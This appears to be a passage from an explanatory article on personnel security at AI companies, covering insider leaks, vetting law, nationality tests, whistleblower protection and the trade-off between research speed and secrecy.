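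At ISL4, the company can try a canary trap, giving each reader a slightly different version of a document so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it. This works well if someone leaks the text itself, but badly if a researcher explains the idea in their own words. RAND also lists compulsory holidays, during which a colleague takes over and may notice something the absent employee had hidden.

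Departures are risky because employees keep what they know and often take it to a competitor. A company can close their accounts, collect their devices and remind them what they may not disclose, but California law voids most agreements that would stop them from joining a rival. A court can still protect particular secrets, as xAI asked one to do. However, a judge can't easily separate a former employer's method from an engineer's general skill.

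A paid break between jobs would make some of a researcher's knowledge less useful. At the pace of progress RAND cites, a researcher who stayed away for eight months would return with methods that, on average, needed about twice as much computing power as the latest ones. The company would have to pay the researcher not to work for those eight months, and a few lasting ideas would still be valuable at the end.

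### What private employers may ask

Employment law limits how thoroughly a company can investigate its staff. Most leading American AI companies are based in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers background reports that an outside firm prepares for an employer. The employer must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

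These protections are sensible for someone whose background check contains a mistake, but they complicate counterintelligence because a foreign agent could learn what investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that candidates should not receive such assessments, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed personnel vetting as one way the government could help willing AI companies. If agencies did the sensitive part of the vetting, they could keep their evidence and give the company only a recommendation on access. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the California procedures for a small set of AI jobs. Either change would help find spies, but an honest employee might lose access because of an error they never get to see or correct.

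### Nationality as a test

A ban on foreign staff would have kept both Ding and the accused OpenAI engineer away from the companies' secrets, but it would also have excluded many of the people who build advanced models. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Some are now American citizens, so a ban would affect a smaller share, but the loss would still be severe.

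American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied a strict version of this rule to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and required a licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

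Just Security argues for looking at contacts and conduct instead. American rules for defence technology already contain such a test, which considers regular travel to certain countries, contact with their agents and continuing financial ties. Only people with sensitive access would face detailed questions, and those who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most.

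This test fits the cases better than nationality does. Ding's secret work for Chinese companies distinguished him from other Chinese engineers at Google, and prosecutors make similar claims about the OpenAI engineer's contacts. The test also covers an American with large debts and a foreign sponsor, whom a nationality ban would miss. But careful spies will hide such contacts, while honest immigrants with family abroad will have many to report. A company that treats ordinary family ties as suspicious could end up discriminating by nationality in practice.

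The approach also leaves some hard cases. Under its rules on defence technology, the United States has a policy of refusing licences for employees who are Chinese nationals, and a developer can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain such technology. Just Security proposes keeping these employees out of work designed to draw out weapons information, such as some chemical and biological tests, while letting them use the models for other purposes.

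### Security staff and whistleblowers

Monitoring software may not be able to distinguish a whistleblower from a spy, because both may open files outside their usual work, save copies and contact strangers. The NIST guidance in the SL5 draft advises companies to watch for disgruntled employees and conflicts with colleagues, because these sometimes precede insider crimes. An employee who keeps complaining about safety could fit that description.

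The risk is greatest at the levels designed to stop state attackers. ISL4 includes checks on publications and social media, reports on personal relationships, and searches when people leave secure rooms. Staff under these rules would find it hard to speak to a journalist or regulator without their employer's knowledge. They would also have less evidence, since compartments might let them see only one part of a problem.

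RAND puts whistleblower reporting and protection at ISL2, well before the most intrusive measures. That order makes sense for security as well as fairness, because employees can spot problems early and may leak them if they have no safe way to report them. At OpenAI, employees warned leaders and the board about weak controls before outsiders demonstrated some of the weaknesses. A useful channel would let staff show confidential evidence to an approved outsider, such as a regulator, without first asking the managers they are complaining about.

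The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October, some apparently for how employees had communicated with evaluators, shows why employees may doubt such promises. A company can have a real need to protect its secrets, but it may also cite that need when it wants to silence criticism. Someone outside the company would have to review such dismissals to determine the actual reason.

### Speed against secrecy

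Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued that companies in such close competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was describing their incentives, and said they care more about moving fast than about being safe from even the strongest foreign adversaries. Some employees who raised concerns at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its management. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and treats protecting its technology as a matter of national importance.

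There are reasons besides impatience to favor openness. AI research grew out of universities, where people argue about unfinished ideas and find each other's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve some of that culture because it attracts researchers and leads to new ideas. Many methods also don't stay secret for long, since another team may discover them within months. Heavy restrictions to protect them could drive away a company's best people without preserving its advantage.

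Defenders of strict security can reply that a company notices slower research every day but may never notice a theft, so it is likely to underrate the danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the two camps among their experts disagreed less than they seemed to. Both camps mostly accepted that strong security was needed and that it was burdensome, but they differed over whether the secrets were worth the burden.

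That judgement depends partly on how far ahead the company is. Suppose it leads its rivals by six months, and a theft of its methods would erase the whole lead. If compartments slow its research by 10%, it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. The compartments are worthwhile only if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. With a two-month lead, they would have to reduce it by more than 60 points.

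That calculation includes only the company's lead, not the danger to everyone else if a stolen method helps someone build weapons. That danger is a reason for governments to demand more protection than a company would choose. The calculation also treats all secrets alike. A developer could put its few most important projects behind strict compartments and leave the rest of its research fairly open, although staff would soon learn which projects matter most, and a spy might too.

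According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, if the industry continues on its present path, it is unlikely to reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Automation could reduce the number of people who need to know each method, and an AI agent can't take a job at a rival or talk too freely at a conference. But agents record much of their work in code, logs and messages, so a method that once existed mainly in a researcher's head could end up in a file that someone can copy.
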